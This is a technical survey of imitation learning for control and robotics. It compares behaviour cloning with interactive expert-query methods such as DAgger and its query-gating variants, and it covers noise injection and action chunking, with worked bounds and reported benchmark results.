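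Queries can also spare the learner from copying behaviour that is hard to learn and doesn't matter. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the correct second action is simple. A cloning learner sees correct second actions only after the expert's first actions, so it has to copy the complicated rule, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct for it at the second step, so the number of rollouts it needs does not depend on |Π|. In a variant of the task, DAgger also needs many rollouts, but AggreVaTe needs few because it observes the cost of each action. Adding these costs to the expert's demonstrations would not help a cloning learner.

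Interaction may also help by letting the learner explore deliberately. In the icy-road example, suppose there were a test track that the expert never visits, but where the expert's answer to a query would reveal how it drives on ice. A learner that went there on purpose could identify the right policy in a few rollouts. DAgger would not, because it only asks about states its policy happens to reach, and its shortfall on Foster and colleagues' version of this task is still of order T/n. They call these examples somewhat contrived, and the examples don't show whether interaction helps on ordinary tasks, only that it can help.

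### Paying for single labels

In an icy rollout, the learner needs only one label, since the other T − 1 would repeat it. Counting whole rollouts doesn't show this waste, so Li and Zhang count labelled states. They weight each queried label C times as much as a label from a demonstration, and assume that C is at least 1 because they expect labelling a state on request to be harder than demonstrating.

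For STAGGER with N queries, one per rollout, and a deterministic, realizable expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ μT · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

The learner in the proof starts with equal weight on every policy in Π and, at each step, samples a policy in proportion to its weight. After each query, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the expert's action. If all the policies are deterministic, this removes the ones that were wrong. The expert's policy never loses weight, so the total weight never falls below 1/|Π| of its starting value. The fraction of weight that remains equals the product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to the expert's actions, so the learner's total log loss is at most log|Π|. This limit doesn't depend on the number of queries, and for a class of 1,000 policies it is 6.9.

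The average loss on the learner's own states is thus at most about log|Π|/N, and the recovery-cost argument multiplies this by μT. The remaining term, 2 log(1/δ), accounts for the chance that the learner samples unrepresentative states. According to Li and Zhang, waiting for the expert to label a whole rollout before retraining can require T times as many labels.

N queries cost as much as CN demonstration labels, or CN/T full demonstrations. With that much data, cloning's bound is about RT log|Π|/(CN), so STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. For example, suppose R = T = 1,000, μ = 10, C = 3 and log|Π| = 10. Ignoring constants and δ, 10,000 queries limit STAGGER's shortfall to 10. For the same cost, cloning gets 30 demonstrations and a bound of 333, about 33 times larger.

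The result depends heavily on how much a single mistake can cost:

| Task | R | μ | R/μ | Cloning's bound divided by STAGGER's, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per step, a mistake costs at most 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 33 |
| One point per step, a mistake can cost everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Success or failure, a mistake lowers the chance of success by at most 1 percentage point | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 33 |
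| Success or failure, a mistake can ruin the attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The ratio compares two guarantees, and the actual difference between the methods may be smaller. The calculation also ignores the effort of running rollouts, as Li and Zhang acknowledge. STAGGER needs 10,000 rollouts to make its 10,000 queries, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a robot that can break. Human experts may also find it easier to correct a short stretch of behaviour than to judge isolated states, so C may depend on the type of query.

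Li and Zhang also compared STAGGER with cloning on their four MuJoCo robots. When queries and demonstration labels cost the same, STAGGER performed better and more consistently, and it often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. For the walking robot, Li and Zhang suggest that queries would be worthwhile even if they cost three times as much as demonstration labels. These savings are far below the factor of 100 that the bounds would allow for equal costs and μ = 10, though the bounds don't strictly cover continuous actions.

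### Experts who act at random

A stochastic expert may take different actions in the same state, as a driver might pass an obstacle on either side. The learner then has to estimate probabilities, and an estimate from n samples is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n. For log-loss cloning of a realizable stochastic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order

√(σ² log|Π| / n) + R log|Π| / n,

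up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its total reward. It is 0 for a deterministic expert and at most R².

With R = T = 1,000 and log|Π| = 10, limiting the shortfall to 10 takes about 1,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert, but about 100,000 if σ² is at its maximum. The number can therefore grow with T² even if all steps share one policy. The increase is much smaller if no single action has much effect on the expected total reward. For example, if no single action changes it by more than one point, σ² is at most T, and about 1,400 demonstrations are enough.

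Queries don't remove the quadratic growth, because the matching lower bound also applies to learners that query the expert. The conclusion therefore stays the same when expert effort is counted per rollout. Querying can help in special cases, such as the two-step task above, where the expert is stochastic. STAGGER's bound assumes a deterministic expert, and Li and Zhang do not prove a similar per-label advantage for stochastic experts.

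Running the learner without querying the expert doesn't remove the 1/√n rate either. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed set of demonstrations and uses its own rollouts to learn the dynamics. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of possible reward functions instead of the number of policies, and there may be far fewer reward functions. But for a stochastic expert, halving the shortfall still takes about four times as many demonstrations, and the paper's lower bound shows this is unavoidable.

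### Experts the learner cannot copy

All the guarantees for cloning so far assume a realizable expert. In practice, a robot may lack a human's joints or sense of touch, and a self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. The learner will then make some mistakes no matter how many labels it gets.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error of log-loss cloning can then depend on the horizon T. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the cloned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert can be about T times that of the policy in Π whose rollouts are closest to the expert's. For example, if T = 100 and the closest policy has a Hellinger distance of 0.01, the cloned policy may have a distance of 0.1. When the total reward is at most 1, this distance also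 bounds how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's, so the guaranteed bound worsens from 0.01 to about 0.1.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues give another cloning method, based on the ρ-estimator, whose error is within a constant factor of the closest policy's at any horizon. It compares each candidate policy with its strongest rival over whole demonstrations, which is too slow for large policy classes. They also prove that the factor of T is unavoidable for any method that fits the policy one step at a time, including some that query the expert, such as forward training. However, the closest policy's squared distance in their example is only 2^(−T), so the theorem does not establish how serious the problem is for larger mismatches.

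A policy can also perform well without resembling the expert. In the earlier two-road example, the expert drives between cliffs and the learner can only manage the longer, safe road. No policy in the class matches the expert's rollouts, so a guarantee based on the closest match is weak, and the demonstrations contain nothing about the safe road. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that the learner must interact with the environment to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. Their method starts the learner from various states and improves its policy from there. They prove that it helps to include states that good policies within the learner's abilities would visit, instead of only the expert's states. A humanoid robot started halfway through an expert's backflip, for example, might be able to finish it but never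 get to that point on its own. The method needs rollouts but no expert labels for the states the learner reaches.

Expert queries may not be enough in such cases. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Gene Li (2025) sketches a proof that the number of queries can grow with |Π| itself instead of log|Π|. For a class of a million policies, that means about a million queries instead of about 14, before other factors. In the task, the learner moves left or right through a branching tree. Each policy in the class follows one fixed sequence of moves, and one of these sequences leads to the full reward. The expert can earn the full reward from anywhere in the tree, so until the last branches it rates both moves as equally good, which doesn't help the learner find the right sequence. Away from that sequence, the learner would have to know the right action in each of an exponential number of final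 states. It must therefore search through the sequences by querying the expert or trying them in a simulator. The result also holds for queries that return only a label, because the expert in this proof gives more information than that, namely the exact value of each action.

Continuous actions cause a related difficulty, even for a deterministic expert. If the learner's steering is always off by a thousandth of a degree, it disagrees with the expert in every rollout, so p is 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that the horizon-independent guarantee is poorly suited to continuous control, because learners can't match the expert as closely as it requires. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that if the dynamics can be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations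 can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. Querying might avoid such errors, but this result doesn't prove that it does. The problem also doesn't appear in every continuous task. Walker2d has continuous actions, and its cloned policies did not get worse with the horizon.

Some evidence suggests that queries are most valuable when the learner lacks information the expert has. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared DAgger with training on expert data alone, using 4,000 simulated episodes for each method. DAgger's policies had lower average costs for every type of expert tested, and the choice of method mattered most for an expert with full information. The improvement levelled off as the data grew, probably because the data already covered the relevant states. DAgger also more than doubled the training time for one of the experts,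 and none of the label counts include this extra computing time.

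## Can the demonstrations be widened so that the learner need not ask?

Every query takes up an expert's time, and a person may find it hard to label actions for a machine they aren't controlling. Instead, the learner can give extra weight to rare states already in the demonstrations, or the expert can demonstrate under conditions that produce more of those states. How far these methods can replace queries depends on whether the learner's model can represent the expert's policy and on which states the expert visits.

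### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* sorts tasks into three regimes by these two conditions, assuming unlimited data. In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, so the error goes to zero with enough demonstrations and a flexible enough model. In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and never visits some of the states the learner reaches, so the extra cost can grow as T²ε unless an expert answers queries there. In the middle regime, called Goldilocks, the expert is not realizable but visits every state the learner will visit, even if only occasionally.

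The density ratio, C, measures how occasional those visits are. For each state, divide the frequency with which the learner visits it by the frequency with which the expert does. C is the largest of these ratios. It is finite in the Goldilocks regime and infinite in the hard one. For a cloned policy with error rate ε on the expert's states,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCμε, T²ε).

The learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, so its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. The recovery-cost argument multiplies this by μT, giving a bound of CμTε. The older T²ε bound holds regardless, so the new bound is tighter only when Cμ is below T.

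Suppose a car's policy receives its own previous action as an input. Drivers usually repeat their last action, so a policy that always does so is nearly always right on the demonstrations. In one rollout in ten, the car is standing at a light that turns green. The driver releases the brake at once, so with T = 100 this state makes up one step in a thousand of the expert's data. The cloned policy keeps braking there, so ε = 0.001. It then stays in that state until the rollout ends, for 50 steps on average, so the state makes up 5 per cent of its own steps and C = 50. If the cost is the number of disagreements, μ = 1 and the bound is 100 × 50 × 0.001 = 5. This equals the number of mistakes the policy makes per rollout on average, while the T²ε bound is 10.

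Researchers have disagreed about why driving policies latch onto the brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argued in 2019 that such policies misidentify the cause of the expert's action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* replies that nothing is hidden from the learner in the tasks they studied, so a flexible model with unlimited data from every state would learn the right rule by cloning. On this view, the failure is ordinary distribution shift, made worse by limited data or a limited model, and correcting for the shift should be enough.

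### ALICE: a simulator in place of new labels

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), from the same paper, makes that correction with a fixed set of demonstrations and a simulator. In each round, it runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates the density ratio at every demonstrated state. It weights the loss at each state by this ratio, adds the result to the losses from earlier rounds and retrains. The expert gives no labels after the demonstrations.

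For the car, the step at the green light would get a weight of 50, which raises its share of the training loss from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A model that can't fit everything would then give up some accuracy elsewhere to get this step right. Once the policy releases the brake promptly, the step's weight drops to 1, and a learner that used only the newest weights might go back to braking. Pooling the rounds guards against this, since the step's average weight after two rounds is still about 25.

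With this loss, the extra cost is at most Tμ(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. The bound no longer contains C, but ε is now the reweighted loss, which for the braking policy is 0.05 instead of 0.001. The bound therefore improves only if the model can lower the reweighted loss. Large weights also rest on few examples. To limit extreme values, the paper suggests raising the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by validation.

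A second version of ALICE borrows its loss from an earlier algorithm, FAIL, and compares the states that follow the learner's actions with those in the demonstrations. This version does not need the density ratio to be finite, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution of states in a single step, which is often a stronger requirement.

The paper reports no scores for ALICE, because cloning left almost nothing to improve on the usual benchmarks. With 25 expert rollouts, cloned policies averaged 5,349 on Walker2d over seven random seeds, against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against 4,487. The largest shortfall was on Ant, where they averaged 3,353 against 4,186 and scores varied widely. Where earlier papers had reported poor results from cloning, the researchers got reasonable ones by optimising for longer or using a different model. These tasks belong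 to the easy regime, so success on them is poor evidence that a method copes with distribution shift.

This is consistent with the savings Li and Zhang found from queries on some of the same robots, because their learners had at most 1,200 labels, while 25 rollouts of up to 1,000 steps can contain 25,000 labels. A more informative benchmark would give the learner a weaker model than the expert's, keep the expert's coverage adequate, and count their disagreements in the states the learner visits.

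### Disturbing the expert

Unlike reweighting, noise injection can create new examples. The system adds a random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out, so the vehicle drifts and the expert has to steer it back. The system records the action the expert intended, without the disturbance, so the dataset contains recoveries that a clean demonstration would lack.

DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017, shapes the disturbance to resemble the learner's errors. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe its rule. At each demonstrated state, take the difference between the learner's action and the expert's, and average the squares and products of these differences into a covariance matrix Σ̂. The noise then has the covariance

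Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances and α is an estimate of the total squared error the finished policy will make in a rollout. If an arm's two joints have average squared errors of 0.09 and 0.01, and α/T is 0.2, the noise variances are 0.18 and 0.02. The learner's errors set the proportions and α sets the size. Nobody knows α beforehand, so it has to be tuned, and each attempt requires the expert to demonstrate on a robot that keeps jerking.

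Wang and Kantor's own method leaves the expert undisturbed and adds the noise to the recordings afterwards. The expert still takes over in every round when the policy is about to fail, but the added noise is meant to get more training data out of each intervention.

To find the proportions of the noise, the method compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's along each recorded intervention. To find the size, it uses the fact that the learner is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. If the program adds a little noise to the expert's action and lets the policy remove it, the result stays close to the expert's action; with more noise, it becomes more like the policy's. Wang and Kantor run such blends in a simulator at 13 noise levels and measure how far from the expert's path each one settles. They fit the curve

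x = W · s / (s + k(1 − s)),

where s is the noise's share of the variance and k is the strength of the expert's pull relative to the policy's. At s = 1, the expert has no influence and x equals W, the policy's own error. With k = 4, a blend at s = 0.5 settles at only a fifth of W. The fit therefore estimates the full error from runs that stay near the expert's path, where the comparison still makes sense.

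The program then samples states around the recorded path with noise of this size. A simple feedback controller generates the actions that lead back to the path, so the extra labels come from the controller, not the expert.

Wang and Kantor tested the method on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The expert was a path-planning program, and the first policy trained on 500 demonstrations. Noise levels are in multiples of the arm's median step.

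| Training data | Success after round 1 | Success after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (no rounds) | 68.0% | – |
| With interventions, no noise | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| With fixed noise of 2 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| With fixed noise of 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| With fixed noise of 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| With calibrated noise | 82.0% | 89.3% |

Most of the improvement over cloning comes from the interventions. Calibrated noise adds 2.8 percentage points on average over the five rounds, about as much as the best fixed level chosen in hindsight. The benefit of calibration is therefore that nobody has to search for that level. The best noise level fell as the policy improved, from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth, presumably because a better policy strays less.

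On a second task, in which an arm reaches for an engine lever using camera images, the success rate was about 58 per cent with interventions alone. Calibrated noise raised it to 68.8 per cent in the first round and 63.4 in the second. With three repetitions and standard errors of four to six points, the second-round gain could easily be due to chance.

### When actions are continuous

DART's noise suits a robot whose actions are numbers, such as joint positions. The horizon-independent guarantees for cloning don't apply well to such robots. For them, cloning's success depends instead on whether small errors shrink or grow.

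Control theory describes this as stability. Take two runs of the same system that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different actions. The system is exponentially stable, in the sense used in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, if the distance between the runs after t steps is at most

A · ρ^t · (initial distance) + A · Σ ρ^(t−k) · (difference in action at step k),

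for some constants A ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. With A = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a one-centimetre displacement shrinks to about 0.35 centimetres in ten steps. A system is open-loop stable if this holds for the dynamics by themselves, when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under the expert if it holds while the expert is reacting to each state.

The paper constructs tasks where cloning is unsafe even when both conditions hold. The learner doesn't know the dynamics, and its policy must be "simple", meaning it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every state. If ε is the smallest error that learning can achieve on the expert's states, the error in the learner's own rollouts is at least of order 1.05^T · ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200.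 The result applies to every algorithm that works only from demonstrations, even one that knows the task cost.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has two quantities, x and y, that should settle at zero. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the next value of x is

- 1.5x + 0.75y + u in system A,
- −0.875x + 0.75y + u in system B,

where u is the action that moves x. The demonstrations used in this part of the argument all have x = 0, and the expert keeps it there by choosing u = −0.75y. The learner copies this, but it has no evidence on how to respond when x is not zero. Suppose it adds ax to the action. An error in x is then multiplied at every step by 1.5 + a in system A or by −0.875 + a in system B. These multipliers are 2.375 apart, so whatever a is, one of them has a magnitude of at least 1.1875, and in that system an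 error grows about 31-fold in 20 steps.

Both systems would settle without any action. In system A, a large x changes y in a way that pulls x back. The learner cancels this pull by copying −0.75y, but it has not learned the response to x that the expert would use instead. The first small error in x comes from another part of the task, where the expert follows an irregular function that no finite set of demonstrations fully determines. In the paper's simulations of such a task, a cloned policy's rollouts got worse during training while its validation loss improved, and random actions did better than the learned policies.

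If the dynamics may be open-loop unstable, the exponential growth that no method can avoid from demonstrations alone can be as fast as 2^T, about a thousandfold in ten steps. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for T = 100. Knowing the dynamics would help in either case, because the learner could then consider only policies that keep the system stable. The paper also proves that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the system is stable under the expert.

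### Committing to several actions at once

The result for stable systems does not rule out policies that are not simple. In action chunking, which is common in robot learning, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several before taking another observation. During a chunk the learner can't respond to its own errors, and in an open-loop stable system the errors then shrink on their own.

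Suppose the learner can enlarge a deviation up to fivefold each time it observes the state, and the system shrinks deviations by a tenth at every step. Over a chunk of ℓ steps, the error is multiplied by at most 5 × 0.9^ℓ, which is below 1 once ℓ reaches 16. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a more general result for true dynamics that are open-loop stable and a learned policy that is stable on the dynamics model implied by its predictions. With sufficiently long chunks, the total squared error in the learner's rollouts is then at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's rollouts. The constant doesn't depend on T, and the necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

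The learner has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. In the paper's tests on a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks improved success drastically, while the number of actions the model predicted mattered much less. The policy in that task commanded the position of the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller tracked the command, so the system the policy controlled was open-loop stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking ruined performance on it.

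### One round of noisy demonstrations

For systems that may be unstable without feedback, the same paper returns to noise injection. The expert gives half of its demonstrations normally and half with random noise of size σ on its actions, all before training starts. If the expert's policy and the dynamics are smooth and the system is stable under the expert, the total squared error of a smooth learner's rollouts is at most of order

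(T / σ²) · (squared error on the mixed demonstrations).

The bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially, and more noise improves it up to a limit set by how smooth the system is. The noise has the same size in every direction and doesn't need to be fitted to the learner. This works because the learner's mistakes, like the noise, enter the system through the actions. Directions in which disturbances grow quickly are dangerous for the learner, but the noisy demonstrations also spread out most in those directions and so supply the most labels there.

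The guarantee requires both halves of the data. With noisy demonstrations alone, the expert's average path drifts from its normal one, and in some tasks an error of order σ⁴ remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner has. The recorded actions must also be the ones the expert intended. On HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions failed badly.

With enough noise, one round of data collection did about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, and it was more reliable than either on a simulated humanoid. The paper concludes that repeated interaction with the expert is unnecessary for near-optimal imitation under its assumptions, but it leaves open how much interaction could help. The experts were trained networks, which can act under any amount of noise. The smoothness assumption can also fail, for example when the expert is a planner that switches abruptly between actions.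 The paper acknowledges that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

### States that no disturbed expert visits

Independent disturbances mostly cancel out, but a learner's errors may all point the same way, so disturbed demonstrations may rarely cover the states the learner reaches. Suppose an expert removes a tenth of a car's sideways deviation at each step, while normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre shifts the car. The car's position in the demonstrations then has a standard deviation of 2.3 centimetres. A learner that copies the correction perfectly but always steers one centimetre too far left settles ten centimetres off centre. The disturbed expert would be at least that far left about once in 150,000 steps, though the noise is as large as the learner's error. Tripling the noise would raise this to about 7 per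 cent of steps. But the guarantee limits how large the noise can be, and in Wang and Kantor's tests the largest noise levels lowered success in the later rounds.

Recoveries that take several steps are a problem for ALICE. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* describes a task in which the expert never leaves the good state and a learner that leaves it needs k correct actions to return. The demonstrations contain no example of the way back, so ALICE has nothing to reweight, and the extra cost can reach T²ε. With queries, the extra cost is at most of order kTε. For T = 100, ε = 0.001 and k = 10, T²ε is 10 and kTε is 1. Disturbing the expert with noise would help if the noise pushed it out of the good state often enough.

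Noise is least useful when the learner has to solve the task differently from the expert. In the earlier two-road example, disturbing the expert's steering produces corrections that show how to stay on the short road between the cliffs. But the expert won't turn onto the safe road, however strong the disturbance, and that is the only road the learner can manage.

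## Which states should the learner ask about?

DAgger asks the expert about every state in a rollout, and many of the answers add almost nothing. The kart's screen changes little in a fifth of a second, so on a straight the human gives nearly the same joystick position for dozens of nearly identical images. DAgger also keeps asking after the policy has become good. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum. With DAgger, the policies reached the expert's level after about 2,300 labels on average, but by the end of the run the expert had given more than 15,000.

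A gate is a rule for when the learner asks the expert or hands over control. A person can act as the gate by watching the robot and stepping in, but the methods below use a program. The ideal gate would rank states by how much a label would improve the next policy. Nobody can calculate that in advance, so each method uses a score that is easier to compute.

### Predicted disagreement with the expert

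SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second model alongside the driving policy. This safety policy predicts whether the driving policy's action π(s) is close to the expert's action π*(s):

safe(s) = 0 if the difference between π(s) and π*(s) is greater than τ, and 1 otherwise.

The safety policy makes this prediction without querying the expert. When the output is 0, the expert takes control until it returns to 1, and the states visited during that time are added to the training data with the expert's actions. The safety policy is less reliable in coverage gaps because it also learns from labelled states and has to extrapolate there, as the driving policy does.

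A single threshold can also make control switch back and forth too often. If τ = 0.3 and the difference at five successive steps is 0.28, 0.32, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.08, control switches four times. LazyDAgger adds a second, lower threshold for giving control back. With that threshold at 0.1, control switches only twice. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) reported 60 per cent fewer switches with LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger on three simulated control tasks. On a robot that handled fabric, the number of switches also fell by 60 per cent, and the trained policy's success rate was 60 per cent higher. In pilot runs by Firouzkouhi and colleagues, however, LazyDAgger often failed to ask the expert, and the policy stopped improving.

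### Disagreement between models

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, use several networks that all learn the same task. Where labels are plentiful, the networks should choose similar actions. Where labels are missing, nothing in the training data forces them to agree. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) writes out the rule, the learner may act in state s only if

|a* − ā(s)| ≤ Δ and σ(s) ≤ σ̄.

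Here a* is the expert's action, ā(s) and σ(s) are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' actions, and Δ and σ̄ are thresholds. The first condition requires the expert's action at every step, so the rule makes the robot safer but doesn't save the expert any work. Menda and colleagues designed it for safety, and they reported safer training and better policies than with other DAgger variants on an inverted pendulum and on HalfCheetah.

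Without the first condition, the gate needs no expert during the run:

1. Run the first of K models for one rollout and store every state.
2. For each stored state, compute the actions of all K models.
3. Compute the standard deviation σ(s) of these actions.
4. If σ(s) is greater than σ̄, put the state on a list.
5. Ask the expert to label the listed states and add them to the data.
6. Retrain all K models and return to step 1.

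The table shows this gate applied to five invented states from a kart race, with three models and σ̄ = 0.1. The last column, which matters later, gives each state's distance to the labelled data. These distances are also invented, and any above 1 counts as unfamiliar.

| State | Steering of the three models | σ | Expert's steering | Does the gate ask? | Distance to labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
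| 1. Straight road | 0.02, 0.00, −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | No | 0.1 |
| 2. Bollard with room on both sides | −0.40, 0.42, −0.38 | 0.38 | −0.40 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 3. Verge | 0.10, −0.60, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 4. New tunnel, road straight | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | No | 3.0 |
| 5. Bend that tightens halfway | 0.40, 0.42, 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.80 | No | 0.3 |

The first model steers wrongly in states 3 and 5. The gate finds state 3 but misses state 5, where all three models make the same mistake. It also queries state 2, where the first model is already right and the models differ only because there are two good ways round the bollard. EnsembleDAgger's first condition with Δ = 0.2 would catch state 5, because the expert's 0.80 is far from the models' average of 0.41. But applying that condition would require the expert to give an action in all five states.

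*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses almost the same gate, but runs one network repeatedly with different units switched off at random (dropout) instead of training several networks. It also asks about the α per cent of visited states with the greatest variance, instead of using a fixed threshold. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10 per cent of the states gave about the same reward as DAgger, although neither method matched the expert.

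Haridas and colleagues also compared the gate with random querying on a car-racing game, with five runs per setting. With 40 per cent of states labelled, every run of both methods produced a policy that could complete a lap. They suggest that consecutive frames are so similar that skipping some does little harm. At 20 per cent, all ten gated runs succeeded (five with 10 dropout versions of the network and five with 25), but only two of the five random runs did. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is weaker evidence than the paper's figure of less than 0.003. At 10 per cent, random querying never succeeded according to the paper's text, but succeeded in 40 per cent of runs according to its table.

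Shared mistakes like the one in state 5 also occurred in practice. In another experiment, DADAgger started with no data and collected 746 labels over 50 rounds. These were enough to train a successful policy from scratch, but 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures. Haridas and colleagues suspect a loop in which the models agree on a wrong action, the gate doesn't trigger a query, and the next policy fails in the same place. They propose making the models more independent of one another, but dropout versions of a single network can be only partly independent.

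### Novelty and risk

A gate can avoid the wasted query at the bollard by ignoring actions and measuring only how unfamiliar the state is. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, do this with two extra networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into a fixed but meaningless set of numbers. The predictor network trains on the labelled states to reproduce those numbers. The novelty score is the squared error

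m(s) = ‖target(s) − predictor(s)‖²,

which is small near the training data and usually large elsewhere. When m(s) exceeds a threshold, the expert takes control and keeps it until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps. This minimum prevents a flood of very short interventions.

The method, RND-DAgger, was most useful when the main concern was how often control changed hands. In a racing game, its policies completed 94.4 per cent of laps, about the same as EnsembleDAgger (95.2) and a version of LazyDAgger (93.9). But the expert took control only 368 times, compared with 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger and 3,437 for LazyDAgger. In a maze game, its policies reached the goal in 71.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 62.6 for EnsembleDAgger and 45.0 for plain DAgger. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2,490, barely above behaviour cloning at 2,455, and the expert took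 over more than twice as often as with LazyDAgger. These figures are averages over eight runs with computer experts.

Biré and colleagues also had a person act as the expert in the racing game. Policies trained with RND-DAgger did about as well as those trained with a person watching the car and choosing when to intervene. The number of demonstrations was similar, but with RND-DAgger the person spent much less time at the screen, because the game could run at high speed until the gate signaled that help was needed.

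However, a novelty gate can select unimportant states and miss important ones. In the table of five states, a gate with a threshold of 1 would make the learner ask about the verge and the tunnel. The tunnel is new, but its road is straight and the kart needs no help there. The gate would miss the tightening bend, which looks like many bends in the data. Random variation in the input causes a similar problem. A flickering screen beside the track would look new every time, so the learner could keep asking about it. RND-DAgger's tests used sensor readings instead of camera images, and Biré and colleagues call such distractions an open challenge.

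*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) therefore combines novelty with an estimate of risk. It measures novelty by how much several policies disagree, and a separate network estimates how likely the learner's action is to lead to success. The expert takes over if either novelty or risk is high. This gate could detect the tightening bend if the risk network had learned from enough failures at similar bends, and could leave the learner in control on a safe straight. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds as percentiles, so the learner queries the expert in roughly the share of states the user has chosen. This makes the expert's workload predictable, but the share doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing.

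### Distance to labelled states

CRSAIL, the method of Firouzkouhi and colleagues, measures a state's novelty by its distance to the K-th nearest labelled state, so it needs no extra network. The main experiments use K = 5. Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray label from making a whole region count as covered.

To set the threshold, the learner first clones the expert's demonstrations and runs the cloned policy. It then computes the distance score of every state visited and picks the threshold R so that a share α of the scores lie above it. With 1,000 states and α = 0.93, R is the 71st smallest score. In later rollouts, the learner controls the whole run. Afterwards, the expert labels every state whose score was greater than R, and the learner retrains.

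This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often new scores will exceed a threshold, provided that old and new scores are interchangeable. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails here because the policy changes, but they still describe α as roughly the fraction of states the learner will ask about. Their results don't match this description. With α at 0.93 or 0.95, CRSAIL queried 3.5, 28 and 37 per cent as many states as DAgger on the three tasks tested. Because the threshold is fixed, the query rate can fall as labels accumulate, so α adjusts how cautious the learner is but does not predict the number of queries.

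The tasks were the double pendulum, a robot arm that pushes a cylinder to a target (Pusher), and Hopper. The experts were trained networks. Each method had the same number of simulation steps and started from five amounts of demonstration data, with five runs for each amount. "Expert level" means at least 95 per cent of the expert's average reward. The table gives the average number of queries, and its "to expert level" columns leave out runs that never reached it.

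| Method | Pendulum, to expert level | Pendulum, whole run | Pusher, to expert level | Pusher, whole run | Hopper, to expert level | Hopper, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 2,322 | 15,554 | 488 | 2,000 | 3,714 | 10,194 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 796 | 1,557 | 298 | 1,083 | 2,129 | 8,790 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 364 | 1,519 | 884 | 1,291 | 1,505 | 2,816 |
| CRSAIL | 252 | 545 | 219 | 565 | 2,338 | 3,738 |

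CRSAIL reached expert level in 74 of 75 runs, DAgger in all 75, EnsembleDAgger in 72 and ThriftyDAgger in 61. The low query counts for EnsembleDAgger presumably leave out the expert actions that its first condition compares at every step.

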